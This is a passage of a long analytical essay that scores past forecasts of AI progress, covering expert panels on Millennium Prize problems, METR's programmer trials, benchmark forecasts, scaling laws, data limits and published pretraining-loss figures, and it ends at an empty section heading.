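Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, at first defended the use of probabilities, arguing that a panel's collective judgment can stand in for the truth when no neutral measure exists. In December the institute changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". The correction was right, because the original sentence had presented a guess about colleagues' opinions as a forecast about AI.

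Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that offering no slower option could pull answers upwards. Murphy replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The objection is reasonable, but the scenario was not ambitious in every respect. It assumed that AI would rarely produce new solutions to difficult problems in 2030, which was out of date for mathematics within a year.

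### Two Millennium problems in one autumn

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven famous problems. Only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved by 2025, when LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve another or "substantially assist" in solving it. The median expert gave 60% by 2040, but the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%. For 2030, the medians were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The conference authors, surveyed in December 2024, expected a longer wait, with a median date of about 2054 for a problem of this kind.

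The superforecaster in that interview, Dan Mayland, had given 40% for 2030, twice the median. He began with a base rate, which was that mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems and that the problems had been open for roughly a century on average. He did not know how much AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks should count. His forecast depended largely on whether to believe Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the beginning of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland was surprised that the other panelists had not given this remark more weight.

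About twenty months later, a rival company, OpenAI, solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company describes how about 10,000 AI agents, working together for 88 hours, proved that it can. Their fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it, which the official version of the problem allows. Translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours.

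Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces much of the route to the solution to the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singular flows by combining an infinite series of well-behaved ones. Their method needed a force that was not smooth, and the AI agents found a way to keep it smooth. Córdoba told the magazine that ten years earlier nobody had believed such a singularity existed, so specialists had been wrong about the answer as well as when it would be found. By 2026, though, a forecaster who knew this work had good reason to rate Navier–Stokes as the open problem most likely to be solved.

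A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about the distribution of prime numbers, seemed much further away. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that his colleagues were "pretty sure" a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas of mathematics. He had also speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

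On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes.

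Tao's guess was 24 years too late, but he may have been right that the problem required new mathematics. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, thinks it is too early to tell how much of the proof is new theory and how much is a clever use of existing techniques. If it does contain new mathematics, Tao's only mistake was to assume that developing it would take decades. That assumption is easy to miss, because until 2026 new mathematics on this scale had always come from people, slowly. The chemist made a similar assumption in going from "no known method" to "no factory for decades".

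The superforecasters' 10% is harder to judge because a single forecast is little evidence of calibration. But the first proof had already come years before most of the panel expected it, which was a reason to doubt low probabilities for the next one.

### How the two-year rule changes the score

LEAP's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. The institute's rules (2022) require that the solution appeared in a qualifying outlet at least two years earlier and that mathematicians generally accept it, which the institute decides at its own discretion. By this standard, AI had not solved any problem as of December 2026.

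For the forecast about 2030 to come true, a proof has to appear in a qualifying outlet by the end of 2028, and the institute has to act promptly after the two-year waiting period. In the only precedent, the process took about seven years. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003, but the waiting period began only after other mathematicians had published full explanations of it, which Communications of the ACM dates to 2007. The prize came in 2010. A similar delay from autumn 2026 would put the prize in 2033.

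The median forecast of 20% for 2030 will score 0.64 if the institute approves a suitable proof in time and 0.04 if it does not. A panel that badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics could therefore score very well. Mayland had noticed the same rule, and he gave only a 2% chance of a solution being approved by the end of 2027 because it would have to have been published by the end of 2025. His Brier score for that date will be 0.0004, which is nearly perfect, although both proofs will be more than a year old by then. He forecast the institute's procedure correctly, which takes a different skill from forecasting mathematics.

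We can't tell from the medians how many panelists had read the rules. The probability for 2030 is a product:

$$P(\text{approved by 2030}) = P(\text{published by 2028}) \times P(\text{approved in time} \mid \text{published by 2028}).$$

Someone who thought publication by 2028 was 40% likely, and prompt approval 50% likely, would have answered 20%. Someone who had never heard of the rule and thought AI had a 20% chance of finding a proof by 2030 would have given the same answer, despite being much more wrong about AI.

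If the forecast probability rises steadily from 20% in 2030 to 60% in 2040, it passes 50% in 2038. If approval takes two to seven years, the typical expert therefore expected a published proof between 2031 and 2036. That is five to ten years after AI found one, a large error but smaller than the conference authors' error of 28 years.

### Virologists and programmers

Biology specialists made a similar mistake about AI. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters, when AI would match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts did not expect this before 2030. Testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. The experts knew the laboratory work far better than AI researchers did, but the timing depended just as much on what language models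 could do, which few of the experts had reason to follow closely.

In the same year, researchers erred in the other direction by overestimating how much AI would speed up programmers. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools, mostly a code editor running Anthropic's Claude models. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Outside economists predicted a cut of 39% and outside machine learning researchers a cut of 38%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

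The programmers did not notice the slowdown, and after finishing they still estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They had used these tools for months on their own projects, but had never seen how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they could not learn from experience whether it made them faster. The trial was small, with plausible results ranging from 2% to 39% slower. Even so, that range excludes anything like the speed-up the experts predicted, at least for these people using the tools of early 2025.

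METR began a second round in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. Programmers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The experiment had also become hard to run because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. They held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most, so METR thought its estimates of the time saved were probably too low. The experts' prediction of 38% may have been wrong mainly about timing.

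By late 2026 METR's own staff were making forecasts that were too cautious. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found AI capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Its team had not expected a substantial effect, and Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster of AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This finding is compatible with the programmers' 19% slowdown, since the tools, dates and kind of work were all different. But anyone who in mid-2025 took that slowdown as a general limit on AI's usefulness would have been wrong within about a year.

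### Forecasts one year ahead

Short-range forecasts of benchmarks have a better record. In late 2024 AI Digest began inviting people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 did. The research group Epoch AI later compared their answers with the outcomes. Most respondents had worked on or studied AI, but few had done so for more than five years. Half of them expected machines that could do every human task by 2030, so as a group they expected much faster progress than the conference authors did.

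| Measure | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
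| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts are good, and the respondents also knew roughly how good they were. Respondents could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, compared with only 58% for revenue. The benchmark figure may make respondents look better calibrated than they were, because they were all forecasting the same five numbers and a different year could have produced a very different percentage.

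The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect, partly because two errors happened to cancel. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best known score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that people who answered before the announcement were around 30% too low and those who answered afterwards were around 10% too high.

The respondents did worse where they had no clear series of measurements to extend. OpenAI raised its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, though the respondents' median probability that it would do so was only 30%. Many had correctly argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, but had overlooked that helping beginners with known threats would also meet the criterion. They expected revenue to keep growing two- to threefold a year, but it grew nearly fivefold.

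People who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later predicted the benchmarks about equally accurately. As in the 2022 tournament, accurate short-range predictions give little help in choosing between long-range views.

### Todd's ranking of the forecasters

In October 2026 Todd compared how all these groups had done over the previous 18 months. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, "and only a little". In Todd's view, a reader would have done pretty well by expecting whatever the leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to eighteen.

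The case against the panels is solid. Most of it uses LEAP questions, which the institute wrote before anyone knew the answers, so Todd could not tailor them. On FrontierMath, the median expert expected 75% by 2030, but AI scored 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Todd includes some of his own embarrassing forecasts, such as 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. He also credits most forecasters with one important success, correctly predicting no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

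His method still biases the result. He chose which of LEAP's many questions to discuss, and he didn't calculate a common score. Several of the forecasts were for the end of 2026 or later, so in October only those that were too low could be identified as errors. The same bias exaggerated the errors of Grace's 2022 panel. It can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it does make the finding that "almost everyone underestimated" look more complete than it is. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies, which he suspects is too high, can't be checked until the year ends.

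Some details depend on the choice of measure. Todd puts AI's score on LiveCodeBench Pro at 53% by the end of 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute gave 33% for the problems it used. Both figures are higher than the panel's 14%. Todd also calls his 7% chance of a solved Millennium problem by December 2027 "woefully off". That is fair if the forecast is judged on the mathematics, but under the Clay rule the official answer for that date will be no, and 7% would earn a Brier score of 0.005.

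The ranking of company leaders is the weakest part of the comparison. Superforecasters and experts give numerical answers to fixed questions, whereas leaders choose what to predict and rarely give probabilities. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Whether he was right depends on whether he meant his own company's code or everyone's. Todd's allowance of six to eighteen months also means that a prediction can count as nearly right even if the event takes three times as long as promised. Panels whose predicted dates were too late would also look better if they were given the same allowance.

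Company leaders have the advantage of seeing models months before the public does, and they can pay for an attempt at the thing they predict. One OpenAI researcher estimated that the company's attempt at Navier–Stokes cost several million dollars, and OpenAI started it within days of hearing a rumour that someone else had succeeded. Hassabis's remark about a Millennium problem was closer to the truth than the median forecast of either LEAP group, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. But leaders also gain from optimism, because investors and recruits hear their predictions. Most of the period covered by their boldest prediction, human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, is still ahead.

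## Predictions that scaling would stop working

The forecasters in the last section did well only when they extended the right trend. Machine learning researchers have measured with unusual care how far a language model's error falls as developers give it more parameters, text and computation. Since 2020, critics have predicted that this scaling would stop working because the money would run out, the text would run out, or no amount of either could produce general intelligence. Headline writers tend to reduce all three predictions to "AI is hitting a wall", but they are different claims.

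### What a scaling law measures

During pretraining, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

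$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. $E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the last is the penalty for having too little text. The other letters are numbers that the team fitted to its data: $A$ = 406.4, $B$ = 410.7, $a$ = 0.34 and $b$ = 0.28, with $E$ at 1.69. For Chinchilla, the team's model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

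$$1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94.$$

Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, $N$, times the amount of training text, $D$, so increasing both tenfold takes a hundred times the computation. This would lower the loss by 0.12, to 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in computation would lower it by only 0.06, to 1.75.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues published an earlier law in 2020 that leaves out the floor and makes loss proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05. Under this law, using ten times the computation cuts the loss by 11% ($10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$), and halving the loss takes about a million ($2^{20}$) times the computation.

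Scaling's strongest believers had published its diminishing returns from the start. In any year, a critic can truthfully say that the latest tenfold increase in computation reduced the loss by less than the one before. To show that scaling has stopped working, the critic would have to find the loss falling more slowly than the scaling formula predicts. Few of the predictions below included such a measurement.

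The formula's constants depend on data and practice, as did the $k_1$ that lithography engineers mistook for a physical constant. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's data in 2024, they estimated the floor at 1.82 instead of 1.69. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the company does not know the floor for its own test data.

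A given fall in loss also doesn't correspond to a given gain in ability. Pachocki's figures use a private test set of OpenAI's own code, so they can't be compared with Chinchilla's. On that set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a conversation, while GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could reason usefully step by step. When a model reached about 0.76, it began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Gregory Lewis's *General capability* (2026) argues more generally that judging whether AI is "hitting the wall" would require a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of extra ability, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature, and that no such scale exists.

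### The bill for computation

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Neil Thompson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues made one of the first detailed predictions of a limit to scaling. They collected results from more than a thousand papers on tasks such as recognising images and translating text, and found that progress had depended heavily on increases in computing power. They concluded that progress "along current lines" was rapidly becoming unsustainable economically, technically and environmentally.

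In a 2021 article for IEEE Spectrum, the team reported that the computation needed for image recognition had grown with at least the ninth power of the improvement, so halving the error rate took at least $2^9$, or about 500, times as much. They projected that training a system to reach, by 2025, a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, would cost about 100 billion dollars.

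The estimated cost of reaching a 5% error on ImageNet is based on a scaling law, and it was never tested. Researchers had cut the error to about 9% by 2022 and then mostly moved on to other tests, partly because many of ImageNet's labels are wrong or ambiguous.

The broader claim is harder to judge because it has no date and no price above which progress counts as unsustainable. Thompson's team also said that methods that used computation much more efficiently would get around the limit. Such methods arrived, so the prediction holds up well as a statement about the methods known at the time, but anyone who took it to mean that AI was about to slow down was wrong. The team had also left open how much companies would pay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than 100 million dollars, which would have seemed absurd for a language model a few years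 earlier. Bohr had also misjudged how much would be spent on separating uranium.

### The supply of text

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, compared the growth of training sets with an estimate of all the text that people had written and put online. They predicted that developers would exhaust the high-quality text "likely before 2026" and the low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They wrote that the growth of models might then slow unless developers found new sources of data or learned to use data more efficiently.

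They revised the paper in 2024. By then other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as books and edited articles, and that a model could read the same text about four times with little loss of benefit. Both findings increased the usable supply. The new estimate was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and the supply was now expected to run out between 2026 and 2032.

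The original date was too early, as the team reported less than two years later. The revised window has only just begun. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a twentieth of the estimated supply.

What would happen if the text did run out? In Hoffmann's formula, $D$ would stay at 300 trillion, and the penalty for too little text would be

$$\frac{410.7}{(3\times10^{14})^{0.28}} \approx 0.036,$$

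compared with 0.163 for Chinchilla. Unlimited further text could therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.036. That looks like a trifle, but since small changes in loss have sometimes come with large changes in ability, the formula can't tell us how much we would miss. It also covers only text that people wrote. Developers now train models partly on text and worked solutions that other models have produced, which the first estimate did not count and which has no obvious maximum.

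Villalobos and colleagues made better predictions than most of the people discussed here. They gave dates and ranges, stated what would prove them wrong, and revised their predictions when it happened.

### Reports of a plateau

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, then called Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg followed with similar stories about Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "there is no wall".

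Sutskever went further at a conference that December. He said that pretraining "as we know it" would unquestionably end, because computers were still improving but the amount of data was not growing. He said there was only one internet, and he called data the fossil fuel of AI. He gave no date. He expected AI to keep improving by other means, including models that reason before they answer, although people often quoted him as if he had predicted that progress would stop.

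Outsiders could not check any of this for two years. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, the physicist behind the 2020 law and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's figures. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) sets them beside an index of ability combining many benchmarks. The table gives some of the values, as reported in 机器之心's Chinese article on Kaplan's piece, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

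| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 (Orion) | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
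| Newest internal Claude | Unreleased | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company measures loss on its own text, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company. The index scores are not strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with the public ones.

The 2024 reports were right about pretraining at OpenAI. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Orion was only slightly better pretrained than its predecessors, as one would expect from diminishing returns.

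The November 2024 stories about a plateau were poor evidence that progress would slow. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by 0.002, while its score on Anthropic's index rose by 22 points. o3 also scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite having a worse pretraining loss. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its own index, on which Anthropic's is modeled, rose by 6 points a year before September 2024 and has risen by 14 a year since. OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month, two months before the stories appeared. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used a different method and put the change in April 2024, seven months before the stories.

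Other measures gave similar results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates of the longest software tasks that models can usually finish, measured by how long the tasks take humans: 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The last estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, but even 5 hours is 75 times GPT-4's figure.

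### Pretraining speeds up again

A stronger version of the plateau claim, that pretraining had reached its limit, has so far been wrong. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

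The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. The test set is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o the company changed how it divides text into tokens. Zvi doubts this explanation but does not rule it out. Anthropic's figures count against it, because they come from different text and also bend. The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 to 0.279 between March 2023 and February 2025, or by 0.018 a year. From April to November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, if we include the unreleased model, or by 0.043 a year, which is more than twice as fast but far less than seven times.

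Improvement in OpenAI's ability scores sped up much less than the fall in its loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about what this means. Lewis's objection applies here too. The units of one measure cannot be converted into those of the other, so a loss that falls seven times as fast does not imply that abilities should grow seven times as fast.

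One likely reason pretraining stood still from 2023 to 2025 is that companies had found a cheaper way to improve their models. If a dollar spent on training a model to reason brings more improvement than a dollar spent on a larger pretraining run, a sensible company postpones the larger run. The plateau would then be the result of a spending choice, and the shortage of data, which was Sutskever's explanation, would have mattered less. OpenAI attributes the change in 2026 mostly to long-running research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to AI helping to design its successors.

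His forecast is nearly impossible to score because of the phrase "as we know it". If the methods behind the gains of 2026 are new enough, pretraining as people knew it in 2024 did end.

### Where the other gains came from

Between 2024 and early 2026, most of the improvement came from two techniques that do not change the pretraining loss. In the first, reinforcement learning, developers give a pretrained model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises or programming tasks. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. The second technique is to use more computation on each answer by having the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies. Reinforcement learning makes these long chains useful by rewarding those that lead to correct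 answers.

Someone who knew everything about pretraining in 2024 could therefore have forecast models' loss correctly and still been badly wrong about their abilities. McGrath and Solter had made the same kind of mistake about cloning.

Better algorithms also let a company train an equally capable model with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the computation needed falls about sixfold a year, which would be 36-fold over two years. Kaplan writes that such progress has been the main source of the growth in abilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single training run.

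Kaplan argues that computation is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, for producing training data and for reinforcement learning. Kaplan does not conclude that scaling no longer matters or that its critics were right.

Two writers have tried to say how much of the credit belongs to computation. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help only large models. In his invented example, a design that uses just part of the network for each token saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes a run four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that stopped scaling would have lost most of that gain, although the accounts would list it under "algorithms". Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from METR's estimate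 that AI itself caused 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. He uses a model in which

$$\text{progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research computation})^{0.45},$$

so that doubling the computation for experiments speeds up progress by $2^{0.45}$, or 37%, even if nobody works any harder. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computation for them. Once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half. Both arguments suggest that scaling has moved from the single training run to the whole research programme.

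The same data can be read less optimistically. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and that neither company has clearly doubled its pace twice. Perhaps each got a single boost from reinforcement learning, with Anthropic a year behind. If so, progress could settle at the new pace, which would presumably lead to new claims of a plateau. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns, according to Zvi, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version.

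Kaplan also has a stake in the argument. Pachocki wants companies to agree not to train models below a certain pretraining loss until they can monitor them better, while Kaplan argues against relying on loss alone. Anthropic has also been asking lawmakers to lower the threshold for regulating large developers from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. Figures showing that loss and computation are poor guides to ability support both Kaplan's argument and Anthropic's request, which is a reason for someone outside the company to check them, though OpenAI's own data show the same pattern.

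### Whether scaling would be enough

Other predictions concern whether scaling will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a report by its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research. The panel had surveyed 475 people, about two thirds of them at universities, and 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

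The website Futurism covered the survey under a headline saying that most AI researchers thought the industry was pouring billions into a dead end, which the respondents had not said. They had been asked whether current methods were sufficient for general intelligence, not how fast AI would improve in the next two years or whether the money would be well spent. A respondent could believe that current methods would fall short of general intelligence and still expect them to write most of the world's software.

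The prediction can't be scored yet and may never be, because it has no date and researchers disagree about whether general intelligence has already arrived. "Current approaches" is also ambiguous. The first reasoning models were six months old when the report came out, so some respondents may have counted reinforcement learning as a current approach and others as the new idea needed beyond scaling. If general intelligence comes from a giant pretrained model with a great deal of reinforcement learning on top, both the 76% and their opponents will be able to say they were right.

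Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award for work on neural networks, has been the best-known critic of scaling. He has called large language models (LLMs) a dead end, and before leaving Meta in 2025 he said that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*). One of his reasons is that errors accumulate as a model writes, an argument that belongs with the predictions about particular tasks. Another is that people learn from far less experience than AI systems do. Transformer's reporter needed about 50 hours of supervised practice to learn to drive, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles.

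LeCun wants systems that learn how the world works from video and other observation. These systems would predict a summary of what happens next, without the details that don't matter, rather than every word or pixel. A robot running an early version at Meta could move objects it had never seen, so the idea has some support.

The word "just" makes the careful version of LeCun's claim close to true by definition and almost impossible to refute, because every leading model already depends on more than scaled-up pretraining. Calling language models a "dead end" is a stronger claim. If it means that they cannot discover anything new, it now looks wrong, since they have proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove. Whether they will ever learn as efficiently as a teenager learning to drive is still open, and the evidence on driving supports LeCun.

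In November 2025 Sutskever said that AI had been in an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". A year earlier he had told Reuters that the age of scaling was the 2010s. He now expected present methods to keep improving for a while and then stall, and thought that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Three months later the loss on OpenAI's test set began its steep fall. That doesn't contradict him if research caused it, and both companies mostly credit research, but it does make the end of 2025 an odd date for the end of scaling.

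In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Sara Hooker, a former head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued that extra training computation was becoming a less reliable way to improve models. Her evidence was that small new models often beat large old ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model released in Abu Dhabi less than a year earlier.

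The comparison between Llama and Falcon is a little weaker than it looks, because computation depends on the product of parameters and training tokens. Llama had 4% of Falcon's parameters but was trained on 15 trillion tokens to Falcon's 3.5 trillion, so it took about a fifth of the computation. Small models also often learn from the outputs of large ones, which have to be built first. Still, Hooker's main point has held up well. Kaplan, whose reputation began with the opposite observation, now makes nearly the same claim, that total computation is now a poor indicator of what a model can do. If "slow death" means that companies will gain little by buying more computers, Kaplan would disagree, as would the companies still buying them.

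### Altman's charge and the sceptics' reply

At Stanford in June 2026, Altman said that sceptical researchers had slowed the field by being too confident about what scaling couldn't do, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He said that some people tie their identity to a position and can't let go of it, and that betting against the scaling of language models now seemed "quite misguided". His main evidence was that an OpenAI model had recently disproved a conjecture that mathematicians had been stuck on. He conceded that models still "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that call for judgment.

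The charge is that the sceptics were overconfident and that they held the field back. Going by the surveys, the first part is fair to many researchers, though less fair to those who, like Thompson and Villalobos, attached conditions to what they said. To show the second, Altman would have to name projects that went without money or people because of the sceptics. *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (The Stanford Daily, 2026) reports that he told a student event in February that OpenAI's early bet on scale had been "incredibly unpopular" and that many researchers had expected existing approaches to plateau. Their doubts may well have kept some universities and rival companies from making the same bet, but they also left OpenAI with little competition and did not stop it from raising money. The evidence that the sceptics held the field back is even weaker than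 the evidence for the claim that *Perceptrons* ended neural network research in the 1970s.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argued in a lecture described by R&D World that scaling laws are "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and that Moore's law eventually stopped holding. He said that Meta's Llama 4 had performed worse than the scaling laws predicted and that GPT-5, after years of promotion, was "just okay". He also cited Richard Sutton, who now agreed that language models were limited. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* had argued that general methods with plenty of computation always outperform other methods in the end.

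Marcus is right that nothing guarantees a fitted curve will continue. But Moore's law is an awkward comparison for a sceptic, because it held for about half a century while experts kept predicting its end. GPT-5 disappointed many users, but it scored 3 hours on METR's measure, 45 times the 4 minutes GPT-4 scored 29 months earlier. The score therefore doubled about every five months, a little faster than the long-run trend. Sutton objects that language models learn from what people have written instead of from their own experience. He is criticising the data and the goal, which is compatible with computation being decisive.

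In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus seized on Altman's remark that there was probably another architecture to find, as big an improvement as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Fourteen months earlier, Altman had written that OpenAI knew how to build general intelligence. Marcus fairly questions Altman's consistency. But expecting a better design doesn't mean expecting the present one to stall, and Altman evidently expects progress from both.

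Everyone in this dispute has something to gain. Altman's company has to persuade investors to keep paying for enormous computers. LeCun has founded a company, AMI Labs, to build the alternative, and Sutskever and Hooker also run companies that depend on finding something better than size alone. Marcus sold an AI company to Uber and has staked a public reputation on being right about language models since 2022. We can't judge who is right from these interests, but they help explain why people with such strong opinions so rarely attach a date and a number to them.

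## Predictions that language models could not do a given task

Some critics of language models predicted that the models would fail at particular tasks, which is easier to check than a claim that scaling will stall. A few of these predictions were proved wrong almost as soon as they were published. Others have held for years, mostly for tasks that require physical work or produce results that computers can't grade.

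### Learning meaning from text alone

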